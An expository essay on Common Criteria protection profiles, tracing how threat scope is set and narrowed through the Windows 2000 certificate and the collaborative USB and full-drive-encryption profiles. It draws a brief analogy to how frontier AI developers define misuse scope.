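# Collaborative protection profiles and shared threat scope, from IT products to frontier AI

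## How a protection profile fixes the threats a product must address

A protection profile is a public document that sets out the threats, assumptions and security requirements for a class of IT products, such as firewalls or operating systems. Profiles are part of Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of such products. A vendor who wants a certificate asks a laboratory to check its product, and can claim that the product meets a profile if one exists for its class. Governments accept one another's certificates under a recognition arrangement, which Cyprus joined in August 2025 as the 36th participant, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A collaborative protection profile is one that vendors, laboratories and government bodies from several countries negotiate.

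A claim that a product is secure means little until somebody specifies which attackers it is secure against. If the vendor alone decides this, it can leave out the attackers its product handles badly and still earn a truthful certificate. A protection profile gives that decision to the people who write the profile. Whether this helps buyers depends on what the writers leave out, and they left out a great deal in a well-known early case, the 2002 certificate for Windows 2000. AI developers, who make public claims about the misuse their safeguards can prevent, now face the same question.

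### Who writes what, and who checks it

The vendor first specifies the exact product and configuration to be evaluated, which the standard calls the "target of evaluation". It then supplies a security target, the document against which the laboratory will check that one product. The laboratory is usually a commercial firm, paid by the vendor. A national body called a scheme oversees evaluations and issues certificates. The National Information Assurance Partnership, a joint effort of the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the American scheme.

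A protection profile is a template for many security targets. Part 1 of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets the rules for both and lists the likely sponsors of a profile: users seeking a consensus on requirements, developers who want a common minimum for their type of product, or a large buyer, such as a government, setting terms for its purchases. The standard does not require a vendor to use a profile, so a vendor can write the whole claim itself in a standalone security target.

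Evaluators then check whether the security controls are sufficient, meaning that they would counter the threats if they worked as described, and correct, meaning that they do work as described. Evaluators judge sufficiency from the security target. To judge correctness, they test the product, read its design documents and inspect the conditions in which the vendor develops it.

How much of this work they do depends on the assurance requirements, which the standard groups into seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level requires more evidence and a harder search for vulnerabilities, but always within the threats and assumptions set out in the security target. The level therefore measures confidence in a claim, and a buyer who knows only the level does not know what the claim is. A certified product can also still have flaws in the parts the laboratory examined. In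 July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security used its *Common Criteria* page to warn users of a certified Cisco router about a vulnerability in it.

### Threats, policies and assumptions

The security problem definition in a profile or security target bounds the claim. It has up to three kinds of entry: threats, organisational policies and assumptions.

A threat consists of a threat agent, an asset and a harmful action. In one of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's examples, a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment remotely copies confidential files from a company network. The board's examples of threat agents also include ordinary users, computer processes and accidents. Authors can describe an attacker by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation, and changing only that description can make theft of the same files easy or very hard to prevent.

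An organisational policy is a rule that the product or its surroundings must enforce, for instance that only administrators with a certain clearance may manage a particular file server. A profile can consist of policies and contain no threats. The profile behind the Windows certificate took this form.

An assumption is a condition about users or surroundings that evaluators take as true. They may assume that users will not write down their passwords, that the product sits in a room with restricted access, or that nobody will connect it to an untrusted network. The board notes that assumptions "are not tested in any way."

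Assumptions can remove threats without naming them. Another of the board's sample threats is a person on the Internet who listens in on confidential communications. A profile that lists this threat must also require something that counters it, most likely encryption. If the author instead assumes that the product will never be connected to an untrusted network, the profile doesn't need to require encryption, because the eavesdropper cannot reach the communications. To notice the omission, a buyer has to read the assumptions as well as the list of threats and work out which threats the assumptions exclude.

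The standard allows assumptions only about a product's surroundings, never about the behaviour of the product itself, since a vendor could otherwise avoid evaluation by assuming that the product behaves securely. Evaluators also examine the security target and the profile as documents, which the board expects to help expose assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product, though this check relies on judgement. The standard treats the security problem definition as axiomatic, so the process of deriving it falls outside Common Criteria. Evaluators therefore have a detailed method for checking that a product solves the stated problem, but very little to help them check that the problem is the right one. The board warns that the usefulness of an evaluation depends strongly on the quality of the definition, and it points authors to separate guidance.

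From the problem definition, the authors derive security objectives and divide them between the product and its surroundings. Every threat must trace to at least one objective. The authors then translate the product's objectives into functional requirements, using the standard's catalogue of phrases, and the evaluators check only the product's share. The result is a conditional statement that the listed threats are countered if the product meets its requirements and the surroundings meet their objectives. The buyer is responsible for the surroundings. Where a security target assumes that administrators are not malicious, for example, the board suggests that a buyer might write punitive sanctions into the administrators' contracts.

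### What a vendor may add, drop or assume

When a vendor claims a profile, the profile's conformance statement sets how closely the security target must follow it. The profile's writers choose one of three types of conformance, and a security target cannot conform partially. The rules below come from the 2022 edition, which Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists as the version in use. The fifth edition of the parallel ISO text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and keeps all three types.

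| Type of conformance | Add threats? | Drop threats? | Add assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No, except those that the profile's authors attached to optional requirements | No | No, with the same exception |
| Strict | Yes | No | Only if they do not take over a threat that the profile assigns to the product |
| Demonstrable | Yes | No, but the vendor may restate them in equivalent terms | Only if they do not weaken the profile's problem definition |
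| No profile claimed | The vendor decides | The vendor decides | The vendor decides, subject to the evaluators' view of what is realistic |

Exact conformance requires the vendor to copy the profile's problem definition and objectives unchanged and to use its functional requirements with only the blanks filled in. The profile may leave some requirements to the vendor's choice and make others compulsory only for products that have the relevant function. A vendor may claim two profiles together only if each explicitly permits the other. Exact conformance is meant to ensure that no certificate under the profile includes a claim that its authors have not considered. The drawback is that a vendor whose product resists additional attacks cannot list those attacks in the security target.

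Under strict conformance, the vendor must keep every threat in the profile and may add more. It must also keep the profile's assumptions, except that it may drop one if the product itself does the job that the assumption left to the product's surroundings. For instance, a vendor could stop assuming a protected network and make the product encrypt its own traffic. One sentence in the 2022 text could be read as forbidding additions, but a correction in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) makes clear that additions are allowed but not required.

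Demonstrable conformance suits a profile that describes a common problem with several possible solutions. The vendor may use different words and requirements if it argues in writing that the result is equivalent to the profile or more restrictive. In effect, the vendor still may not drop a threat. Evaluators have to judge equivalence, whereas under exact conformance they can largely compare two texts line by line.

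No type of conformance lets a vendor drop a threat that the profile contains, or avoid addressing it by assuming it won't occur. This constrains a vendor acting alone, but it does nothing about threats that the profile omits.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 the American scheme certified Windows 2000. The certificate covered the Professional, Server and Advanced Server versions, each with Service Pack 3 and one other patch, on a list of Compaq and Dell machines. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) records that the product met EAL4, with an added requirement on how Microsoft corrects flaws, and conformed to a government profile. Microsoft (2002) called the certificate a milestone towards "Trustworthy Computing", its security programme, and told customers that such certificates would help them compare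 products.

The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) replaced class C2 of the US Defense Department's December 1985 evaluation criteria and took its requirements from that class. It covers general-purpose operating systems and requires controls on which users can access which files, as well as a log of what users do. The agency described the protection as appropriate for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It said the profile was not meant to stop determined, well-funded attackers and did not fully address malicious developers or administrators.

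The profile lists no threats. The agency derived every objective from three policies: only authorised users may access the system, they may reach only the information they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do. The profile also makes seven assumptions. Two concern the physical protection of the machines, and three concern people: competent managers, administrators who are neither careless nor hostile, and users who cooperate "in a benign environment". The last two are that cables and peripheral devices are adequately protected, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security rules, which excludes most of the Internet.

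Microsoft's security target added to this baseline. SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002), which the contractor SAIC prepared for Microsoft, lists nine threats that the profile lacks, among them tampering with the audit log, unauthorised access to the system and a fake logon screen that captures passwords. It also adds three policies. SAIC kept all seven assumptions word for word, or nearly so, and the added threats therefore operate inside the same fence: an unauthorised user may try to get into the system, but no computer outside the organisation's control is there to help. (SAIC's testing laboratory also carried out the evaluation, with validators from the Aerospace Corporation overseeing it for the scheme.)

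SAIC used these assumptions to justify the document's security requirements. It justified EAL4 partly by assuming that users would behave cooperatively, and gave the same assumption as the specific reason that medium-strength password protection was enough. Common Criteria had a standard requirement that a system always protect its security data in transit between its parts. SAIC replaced it with a requirement that Windows *be able to* protect the data, reasoning that constant protection was unnecessary because all parts of the system would be physically secure. An administrator could switch the protection off without leaving the certified configuration.

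Even the official documents were inconsistent about these assumptions. The profile assumes that users will cooperate, but the validators wrote that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and might try to bypass the security controls, while also describing the expected setting as relatively benign. A charitable reading is that both texts describe colleagues who might snoop but will not mount a serious attack. Still, a buyer comparing the two would have had trouble deciding which users the certificate covered.

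### Shapiro's criticism and the case for the profile

Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, responded to the announcement with a short, widely circulated essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Shapiro's advice, drawn from the profile's overview, began, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail." Users should also install no software unless they completely trusted its developer, which Shapiro thought probably ruled out a word processor. The essay argued that the certificate gave buyers good reason to believe Windows 2000 met the profile's requirements, but that those requirements were inadequate.

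Shapiro's general point was that a buyer learns nothing useful from an assurance level without the profile. If a buyer needs software that paints the screen black, a vendor can write software that very reliably paints it red, have it evaluated at EAL4, and hold a valid certificate for something the buyer has no use for. Shapiro argued that with requirements this weak, there was little point in paying for a high level of confidence.

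The second half of the essay, on what EAL4 involves, is less fair. Shapiro compared the evaluation to an audit in which the accountant confirms that the paperwork exists but never checks a figure, and wrote that EAL4 did not require anyone to examine the software. But the assurance requirements in the security target include a detailed design and a sample of the source code. By the validators' account, the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, repeated the manual tests, and devised more tests where it found Microsoft's coverage thin. None of this shows that EAL4 was enough. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) records an exchange on a cryptography mailing list in which the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that businesses did consider EAL4 products good enough for serious deployment. Shapiro agreed that they thought so but replied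 that they were wrong, since attackers routinely broke into such systems. Shapiro was also working on a rival research operating system and expected it to reach EAL7.

There are good arguments for the profile. The National Security Agency put the warning about determined attackers in the overview, where a purchasing officer would see it first. The requirements made sense for an office network with no outside connections, which is roughly what the assumptions describe. Shapiro conceded that the profile was the most complete one for operating systems then available and that commercial Unix systems were no better, though harder to penetrate. Microsoft vice president Mike Nash pointed out in an interview for the company's press site that a rival system, Sun's Solaris, held a certificate under the same profile. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained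 that people on all sides misread and overstate what an assurance level shows about a product's security.

This defence clears the profile's writers of deceit, but it does not make the certificate informative about the product as people used it. The security target describes Windows 2000 as a distributed network operating system, with features for private connections across networks, yet the assumptions exclude much of what a network operating system has to withstand. The level, EAL4, was also easier to repeat than the assumptions, such as the condition that every connected computer be under the same management. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a later draft of the ISO text, cautions purchasers that an evaluation has meaning only for the properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used.

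This exclusion complicates the hope that a shared profile will stop vendors from choosing convenient exclusions, because a government agency, not Microsoft, wrote it into the profile, carrying over requirements from 1985. Every vendor that claimed the profile could then use the same exclusion. Solaris and Windows shared it, so comparing their certificates would not have revealed it. A vendor could go further than the profile required, as Microsoft did with its nine threats, but it had little commercial reason to give up an assumption that its competitors kept.

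### Why the American scheme made profiles mandatory

Worse problems arose when each vendor wrote its own security target and advertised an assurance level. Profiles were optional, and Jarvis observed in 2004 that they had not caught on as their promoters expected because they took independent groups a lot of time and effort. Without a shared profile, two firewalls certified at EAL4 might have been evaluated against entirely different threats. A vendor could also raise its product's level by paying for more scrutiny of the same narrow claims, and so earn a higher rating than a rival whose product resisted more attacks.

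The American scheme archived the *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d* on 9 December 2009, according to the sec-certs certificate database. Around that time it began requiring vendors to use profiles it had approved, and it later stopped measuring products by assurance level. It made the change for two reasons. Certificates for one type of product now cover the same threats, so buyers can compare them. Profile authors can also write specific tests for each security function, which leave less to an individual laboratory's judgement than a general level does. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), by the testing firm atsec, calls this the specification-based approach and pairs it with exact conformance. It places strict and demonstrable conformance under an attack-based approach that still uses the levels. The members of the recognition arrangement started a trial of exact conformance for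 collaborative profiles on 31 July 2017, and the 2022 edition made it part of the standard.

Some vendors still write their own scopes elsewhere. *Current certifications*, published by the Swedish firm Combitech, lists a 2026 certification of an OpenText login product at EAL3, with "None" as its protection profile.

Frontier AI developers are in much the same position as those vendors. Each writes its own misuse scope, the set of attackers and attacks covered by its claim that people cannot use its model to cause serious harm, and so chooses its own exclusions. A shared profile could take that choice away from individual developers, but given the Windows 2000 case, readers would need to check the profile's assumptions first.

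## USB storage devices and the process for negotiating a collaborative profile

The American profiles gave buyers a common threat scope, but only the US government had approved them, and vendors could face different requirements abroad. In 2012 the members of the recognition arrangement agreed to develop profiles together, with encrypted USB drives as the trial case. The trial supplied the template for every later collaborative profile. The USB profile took about six years to write, and by May 2021 its own community could not list any government that had formally committed to using it.

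### How the recognition rules changed

Evaluations are expensive, so vendors care a lot about which countries accept a certificate. A vendor can spread the cost of a widely recognised certificate over a large market, as atsec (2012) pointed out, but a customer who insists on an evaluation outside the arrangement must pay all of it. At that time the arrangement covered assurance levels 1 to 4, whether the threat scope came from a profile or from the vendor.

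The Management Committee of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), on which the member states sit, met in Paris on 17 September 2012 to change this. Its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) describes growing interest in collaborative profiles that several countries can use for procurement. The committee promised vendors and laboratories access to the work and a chance to influence it. It also wanted the profiles to be "tools for fair competition".

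Every country supported collaborative profiles, but they disagreed about how to treat all other certificates. The committee proposed recognising these only up to level 2, and two countries objected. The committee did not publish their names or reasons. One drawback of the limit is that a vendor with a level 4 certificate for a product that had no collaborative profile would lose foreign recognition for part of the work it had paid for.

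The revised arrangement of 2 July 2014 kept the limit. Members recognise a certificate against a collaborative profile with assurance activities up to level 4, and any other certificate only up to level 2. A vendor that wants recognition at level 3 or 4 therefore has a reason to join the negotiations. But a vendor can still write its own security target, choose its own exclusions and have the result recognised abroad at level 2.

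Helmut Kurth of the testing firm atsec doubted that the plan would work. In atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website, none of them collaborative, and knew of no community close to publishing one. Kurth accepted the idea of collaborative profiles but thought the standard and its evaluation methodology were too weak a basis for them. The arrangement also lacked good procedures for checking that schemes and laboratories were competent.

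Kurth based part of this criticism on the 18 months he had spent helping to write a profile for general-purpose operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on the basic functions by leaving out useful security features that some of the products lacked. Agreeing on how to evaluate those functions was "hard to impossible". The two operating systems that served as models had different customers, architectures and development methods. When somebody asked whether evaluators of an open-source product could read its source code, one scheme at first objected that this would make evaluations impossible to compare. Kurth concluded that a community that didn't start with a shared view of testing was very unlikely to produce anything useful. As an evaluation business, atsec had a stake in how such disputes ended, but the USB project later ran into similar trouble.

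### From a request to a published profile

The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), the arrangement's technical committee, set up a working group on USB storage with members from 12 countries. The group's way of working became the prototype for a general process, according to Common Criteria's *International Technical Communities and Collaborative Protection Profiles*. The current rules are in *Establishing iTCs and cPP Development* (CCMC-015, October 2023), a procedure for international technical communities (iTCs) and collaborative protection profiles (cPPs). This procedure is the only route to a collaborative profile. The CCDB's *Technical Community Policy Guidance* (2024) tells ordinary technical communities not to write collaborative profiles, and a community that wants to do so must first convert to an international one under the 2023 procedure.

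The process starts with a request for a profile and a check that one is needed. The next step is to write the essential security requirements, a plain-language document that sets the scope of the security problem before formal drafting begins. It describes what products of this type must protect and may name threats that are out of scope. The public can comment on it. For USB storage, the government working group wrote this document as a statement of its members' common needs, so governments had set the initial scope before the vendors formally joined.

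Governments then publish position statements about the proposed profile. Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Device Position Statements* explains that these are free-form, non-binding comments. They are meant mainly to help vendors. A company that joins may have to send engineers to meetings for years, so it first wants some idea of which governments are interested.

The international technical community forms next, with at least two vendors. It should also include evaluators and government experts who know the threats to this type of product. Common Criteria asks vendors to send technical staff, on the grounds that success depends on continual work among engineers, although marketing people and certification specialists may be useful at a first meeting. The community becomes official only once the Management Committee endorses it.

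The community agrees its terms of reference, writes the security problem definition and turns this into a full profile. It also writes supporting documents, which tell laboratories what to examine and test for each requirement. Laboratories must follow these documents. For example, a working draft for USB devices on the Common Criteria website was to be mandatory for every evaluation against the profile. After the community publishes the profile and supporting documents, each government decides whether to issue an endorsement statement, and the community continues to maintain the profile.

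The table sets these steps beside the record of the USB project.

| Step | Who decides | USB storage |
|---|---|---|
| Request and check of need | Member states | Working group from 12 countries |
| Essential security requirements | The government working group, in the USB case | Complete by the time eight countries took positions on them |
| Position statements | Each government separately | Eight published, October 2013 to August 2014; Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Turkey listed as "TBA" |
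| Formation of the community | Its members, with the Management Committee's endorsement | Terms of reference approved in July 2014 |
| Problem definition and profile | The community | Problem definition in August 2014, first public draft in July 2015, final text in December 2019 |
| Supporting documents | The community writes them and member states approve them | Published in November 2020, with review still pending years later |
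| Endorsement statements | Each government separately | None listed by May 2021 |
| Maintenance | The community | Project manager's post vacant in May 2021 |

### What governments and vendors each control

Governments have most influence at the start of this process, when they can decide what a profile is for, and at the end, when they can decide whether to use it when choosing products to buy. In between, the community alone decides the content. Government experts take part as members, but no government has formal power to add or remove a threat.

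Member states approve the supporting documents. These documents interpret the shared evaluation methodology, so an error in them could lead laboratories in different countries to apply the standard differently. Nobody outside the community has to approve the community's decisions to exclude threats, even though governments check how laboratories will test the requirements.

A government that finds the scope too narrow can refuse to endorse the profile. Unlike a position statement, an endorsement statement is a formal commitment, and the government has to explain how it will carry out that commitment. For example, according to Common Criteria, a government may make the profile a mandatory, preferred or recommended condition for certain purchases, or put conforming products on an approved list. Vendors want those sales, so the prospect of a refusal should make them listen to government experts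 during drafting. Refusal is crude, though, because it comes when the text is finished and applies to the whole profile, including the parts the government likes.

The rule that at least two vendors take part prevents one company from writing a profile around its own product, but it gives less protection against leaving out threats that all the vendors would prefer to exclude. The evaluations of Windows 2000 and Solaris both assumed a benign environment, and it is not clear that having the two vendors negotiate a profile together would have changed that.

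The community must also follow six principles that the World Trade Organization uses for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. For example, public drafts serve transparency, and the Common Criteria's *USB Portable Storage Devices* page served openness by letting anyone ask to join by e-mail. These principles exist mainly to stop standards from becoming trade barriers, so they protect rival suppliers better than they protect users. An assumption that makes life easier for every supplier doesn't create such a barrier. "Effectiveness and relevance" comes closest to a check on content, since a profile that ignored the main threats to a product would probably not be relevant, but the principle doesn't specify which threats those are.

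Negotiation pushes a collaborative profile towards the minimum that everyone can accept. Under a consensus rule, a vendor whose product lacks some protection has reason to object to a requirement for it. Governments also have reason to be cautious, because making a profile compulsory when only one company can satisfy it would give that company a monopoly. Countries also differ in what they need, so a document that all of them can use has to concentrate on the needs they share. The USB iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for USB Portable Storage Devices* describes its contents as a "minimal set of security requirements" for all such devices, on which later profiles would build.

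A minimum can still be useful because it rules out the worst products and gives every bidder for a contract the same target. But the USB profile also requires exact conformance, so a company whose drive resists further attacks has to persuade the community to revise the profile or pay for a separate evaluation. As a result, buyers comparing certificates can see little beyond the agreed minimum.

### The threats in the USB profile

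The profile covers a drive that does all its encryption itself, without relying on software on the computer. The drive generates a random key and uses it to encrypt every file. It stores this key in permanent memory only after encrypting it with a second key, which it derives from the user's passphrase through a chain of operations. When the user enters the correct passphrase, the drive derives the second key, decrypts the first and holds it in temporary memory for the session. A thief who opens the casing and reads the memory chips should find only encrypted files and an encrypted key.

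The community lists five threats:

- An attacker reads the user's files, either through the USB connection or by physically opening the drive.
- An attacker alters the drive's own software or settings.
- An attacker finds a key, or works one out because the drive generated it with too little randomness.
- An attacker guesses the passphrase by trying many possibilities.
- An attacker installs an unauthorised update.

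The community lists the requirements that counter each threat and explains how they counter it. For instance, to prevent guessing, the drive must delete its encryption key after a set number of consecutive failed attempts, which makes the files permanently unreadable, even to their owner.

The community's description of the update threat includes an attacker who reinstalls an old version of the software to exploit a flaw the vendor has since fixed. A drive that accepts updates must check that each one is genuine, but an old update from the vendor is genuine too. Blocking such a rollback takes a separate requirement, which the community made optional. A vendor can therefore earn a certificate for a drive that doesn't counter part of a listed threat, and a buyer would have to look up the optional requirements in the security target to find out whether the drive blocks rollbacks.

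### The threats it leaves out

The profile requires a drive to resist only attackers with "basic" attack potential, the lowest grade on the Common Criteria scale. Mathematical attacks on the encryption are out of scope. The profile also doesn't cover phones, cameras or media players that contain memory, and the drive's owner must not start up a computer from the drive.

The larger exclusions are in the assumptions. One is that the computer is free of malware that could interfere with the drive, and that only authorised users have access to it. Another is that communication between the computer and the drive is protected against eavesdropping and tampering. There is a good case for the first, because a drive has to provide readable files once its owner unlocks it, and it can do little about what an infected computer then does with them. But one of the two uses the community had in mind is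 carrying sensitive data between computers, so the owner has to be able to trust both machines. Somebody who uses a certified drive at a client's office or a print shop is probably outside the conditions of the certificate.

The community also noted that an attacker who altered the drive's own software could use the drive to infect computers, and it required protection for that software. In a footnote, it added that preventing the spread of malware is not primarily the drive's job and that the profile offers no such protection for the user's own files, so a certified drive can carry an infected document as easily as any other drive.

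The exclusion of returned devices appears at both the start and the end of the process. An example of essential security requirements in CCMC-015 excludes attacks in which somebody tampers with a device and then returns it to its user. The profiles for drive encryption have a comparable exclusion. In the finished USB profile, the USB iTC handles this by assuming that owners who get back a missing drive, or who left one unattended, will throw it away if they have reason to suspect tampering.

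A traveller might leave a drive in a hotel room, where an intruder modifies it to record the next passphrase, then returns the following day to collect the passphrase and the files. A traveller who suspects nothing will keep using the drive, and a competent intruder will try to avoid raising suspicion. The assumption therefore works best against clumsy tampering. A stricter rule, to discard any drive that has been out of its owner's sight, would cover this case, but few people would follow it. Requiring the drive itself to resist or reveal tampering would protect users better, though it would presumably raise the price and disqualify some products.

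A buyer could easily miss this exclusion because the first threat on the list mentions attackers who make "physical modifications to the device", which seems to cover the hotel intruder. Only the explanation underneath shows that the community relies on the drive's encryption to deal with a thief who keeps the drive, but makes the owner responsible for the risk that a recovered drive is no longer safe.

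### What became of the USB profile

The community agreed on the threats quickly. On 30 October 2013, the United States became the first country to take a position on the essential security requirements. The community had version 0.6 of its security problem definition by 29 August 2014. It released a draft of the full profile for public review in July 2015 and had revised the draft five times by January 2016, when it addressed comments from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.

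Cryptography then delayed the profile for years. Governments tend to be reluctant to rely on one another's judgement about encryption, so the profile includes a policy that a drive's algorithms and key lengths must satisfy the "national authorised cryptographic authority". To avoid a different list for each country, the community took its detailed requirements from a common set that a working group of the Development Board was still drafting. In September 2016 and again in October 2018, the community updated the profile to match the group's work. During another public comment period in late 2018, some evaluation activities in the supporting document were still incomplete, including those for random number generation.

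The community finished the profile on 13 December 2019 and published it on 10 November 2020. A status sheet from the USB iTC (2021), dated 3 May, shows that the argument about testing was still going on. The American scheme and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, had commented on how to evaluate the cryptography, and the community had responded and was waiting for a reply. It expected to publish an updated version that month, but it had no project manager and listed no endorsement statements. Its chair was Dag Stroman. Kurth had sent him a long list of objections to the vision statement in October 2012.

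This is close to what Kurth described with operating systems, where people could agree on what a product should do but got stuck on how to test it. It also suggests that the threat scope was not the hard part, at least for a product as simple as a USB drive. But the scope may have been easy to agree on because so many of the difficult cases, such as the infected computer and the returned drive, had been put into the assumptions.

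Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*, in a version no older than February 2025, lists the profile among those whose supporting documents have not completed review. The first scheme to use those documents is supposed to check that they comply with the standard and report any problems. This suggests, but does not prove, that no scheme had yet completed an evaluation of a product against the profile. A later version of the list, with entries from March 2026, still includes the profile.

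Vendors had little reason to be the first to use the profile. The revised arrangement recognises collaborative profiles up to level 4, but the USB community chose assurance requirements that correspond to level 1. A company could instead write its own security target, with its own exclusions, and have it recognised abroad at level 2. The profile's remaining attraction was possible sales to governments that required it, and those sales depended on endorsements. Twelve countries had joined the original working group and eight had published position statements, but these steps showed interest without guaranteeing sales.

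Kurth's prediction that collaborative profiles were "bound to fail" was nevertheless too sweeping. The Management Committee later endorsed communities for seven other product types, including databases, full disk encryption and network equipment. Some of their work has received official support. For example, the 2026 Common Criteria list includes a firewall module issued that March with an endorsement statement.

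## Drive encryption and network devices: what two collaborative profiles leave out

The collaborative profiles for drive encryption and network devices are further along than the USB profile. Common Criteria lists certification reports for earlier versions of both, and the drive maker Seagate says it has held a certificate under the drive encryption profile since 2018. Their exclusions therefore affect products that people can buy. The network device community published a new version on 25 November 2025 and the drive encryption community on 12 March 2026, so both have had a chance to reconsider what they leave out.

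### A lost device that is switched off

The international technical community for full drive encryption, the FDE iTC, covers products that encrypt everything on a drive except the small area a computer needs to start up. The drive may be external or inside a server, laptop or tablet, and the encryption may run in software, hardware or both. FDE iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption* (2026) comes in two volumes because different companies often supply the two halves of a product. One volume covers the part that derives a secret value from the user's password or token. The other covers the "encryption engine", which uses that value to unlock the key that encrypts the data. A complete software product needs both volumes, but a self-encrypting drive, which encrypts data on its own chip, needs only the engine volume. The threats and assumptions below come from the engine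 volume.

The community wrote the profile for one situation, a device "lost or stolen while powered off without any prior access by an adversary". The thief has the drive but not the password. If the product works, the thief can do no better than try every possible key, and there are far too many. The profile lists eight threats:

- The thief connects the drive to a computer under the thief's control and reads its raw contents.
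- The thief guesses the password or PIN repeatedly.
- The thief looks for keys left in unencrypted parts of the drive or elsewhere in the computer.
- The thief tries every possible key, which is practical only if the vendor chose a weak algorithm.
- The thief uses data that is certain to be on the drive, such as blank regions or operating system files, to work out the key.
- An attacker tricks the owner into saving a specially chosen file, for the same purpose.
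- An attacker alters the drive's firmware, the software built into it, by sending it commands.
- An attacker installs a malicious update.

The profile also makes seven assumptions, including that the computer is free of malware, that users follow their training, that any cryptography supplied from outside the product is sound, and that nobody can tap the link between the product's two halves. Another is that the owner turned on encryption before putting sensitive data on the drive. Somebody who encrypts a laptop after a year of use may have left readable fragments in damaged sectors, where forensic tools can find them.

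The profile covers stolen devices, but it also assumes that the device is physically protected. According to the community's rationale, this assumption applies to the time before the theft, so the thief must not have had an earlier opportunity to alter the machine. The seventh assumption, about how owners switch their devices off, excludes the most.

### Sleeping laptops and cold-boot attacks

Encryption software normally keeps its key in working memory while the computer is on. Memory chips hold their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer if cooled. An attacker who reaches a running machine can therefore mount a cold-boot attack by cutting the power, restarting the machine with other software and reading the key from memory.

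The FDE iTC deals with it by assuming that owners stay with their devices after switching them off until the memory is blank, "so memory remnant attacks are infeasible." Owners must also not walk away from a computer that is only locked, and should instead shut it down or put it into a state such as hibernation. (In the text, a locked computer leaves sensitive information in "non-volatile storage", which is presumably a slip, since the keys are in ordinary memory.)

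The product must also destroy its unencrypted keys when the machine enters a power-saving state that the vendor claims is safe. Evaluators check this requirement by reading the vendor's documents. The profile prescribes no test for it, although separate requirements cover the methods of erasing keys. After a sudden loss of power, a machine can appear to have shut down properly while the keys are still in memory. The vendor only has to warn users about this and tell them what to do.

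A closed laptop stolen from a café table is often asleep. *Self-encrypting deception*, by Meijer and van Gastel, points out that virtually all encryption products, including Windows' built-in BitLocker, keep a secret in memory during sleep so that the owner doesn't have to enter it again on waking. A certificate under the profile gives the owner of a sleeping laptop no assurance, even though a sleeping laptop and one that is switched off look much the same from outside.

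One reasonable argument for leaving this case out is that a computer using encrypted files must hold the key somewhere, and an attacker who controls the machine can probably get at it. But partial defences existed before the community began drafting in 2014. Meijer and van Gastel cite software from 2011 that keeps the key in the processor's registers instead of working memory. The community could have made such a defence an optional requirement. Without that option, exact conformance prevents vendors from including the defence in their security targets.

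Meijer and van Gastel argue that self-encrypting drives do not solve the problem, even though the key that encrypts the data stays inside the drive. The computer usually keeps a secret that can unlock the drive after sleep, so a cold-boot attack can recover that secret instead. The drive also has to hold its own key in memory, and many drives have a debugging port through which an attacker can read it. Other researchers have demonstrated "hot-plugging", in which an attacker moves a drive to another computer while it is still powered and unlocked.

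### Devices that come back

The profile also excludes what the community calls the "lost and found" problem. An attacker takes a disk, alters the unencrypted code that starts the computer, and leaves the disk where its owner will find it. When the owner starts the machine, they type the password into the attacker's code. The same exclusion covers "evil maid" attacks, in which someone tampers with a laptop left in a hotel room. The USB profile excludes the same kind of tampering with USB drives.

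The USB community excluded returned drives by assuming that suspicious owners would throw them away. The FDE iTC states its exclusions more directly, without relying on anyone to notice tampering. It names the lost-and-found problem in the introduction to its list of threats and evil-maid attacks in its description of the product's use, so a buyer who reads either passage will learn of an exclusion.

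Meijer and van Gastel left evil-maid attacks out of their own study, and their reasons partly support the community's choice. They know of no meaningful countermeasure against a hidden device that records keystrokes. Altered software is easier to deal with because many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can release a key only if the start-up software is unchanged. The profile excludes both attacks, although vendors have a workable defence against altered software.

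### Drives that opened without the password

Meijer and van Gastel chose a setting close to the profile's central case. The attacker holds a powered-down machine, and the owner knows this and will not type the password again. For example, border officers may have taken a traveller's laptop into a back room. Meijer and van Gastel examined nine models of solid-state drive from three manufacturers, which together made roughly 60% of such drives sold between 2014 and 2018.

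The researchers extracted the drives' firmware and reverse-engineered it. They rated five models as compromised and a sixth as probably compromised. Two more were vulnerable only in certain settings, and the ninth was probably safe.

The Crucial MX100 had the simplest flaw. When the owner entered a password, the drive compared it with a stored value and unlocked if they matched. But the drive did not use the password to derive or decrypt the key, so everything needed to read the data was already on the drive. The researchers attached a debugging device to a port on the circuit board and changed the password check in memory so that the drive unlocked with any password.

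Crucial designed the later MX300 more carefully. The drive encrypted its keys with a master key, and the master key with the password. However, when BitLocker set up the drive, the firmware also stored copies of the master key that an all-zero password would unlock. The researchers gained control of the drive by rewriting a chip on its circuit board with an external device, then used one of those copies.

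BitLocker made the consequences worse because, by default, it switched off its own encryption if a drive could encrypt data itself. Many Windows users therefore depended on these drives without knowing it. After the researchers published their findings, Microsoft released a preview version of Windows in which BitLocker used its own encryption by default.

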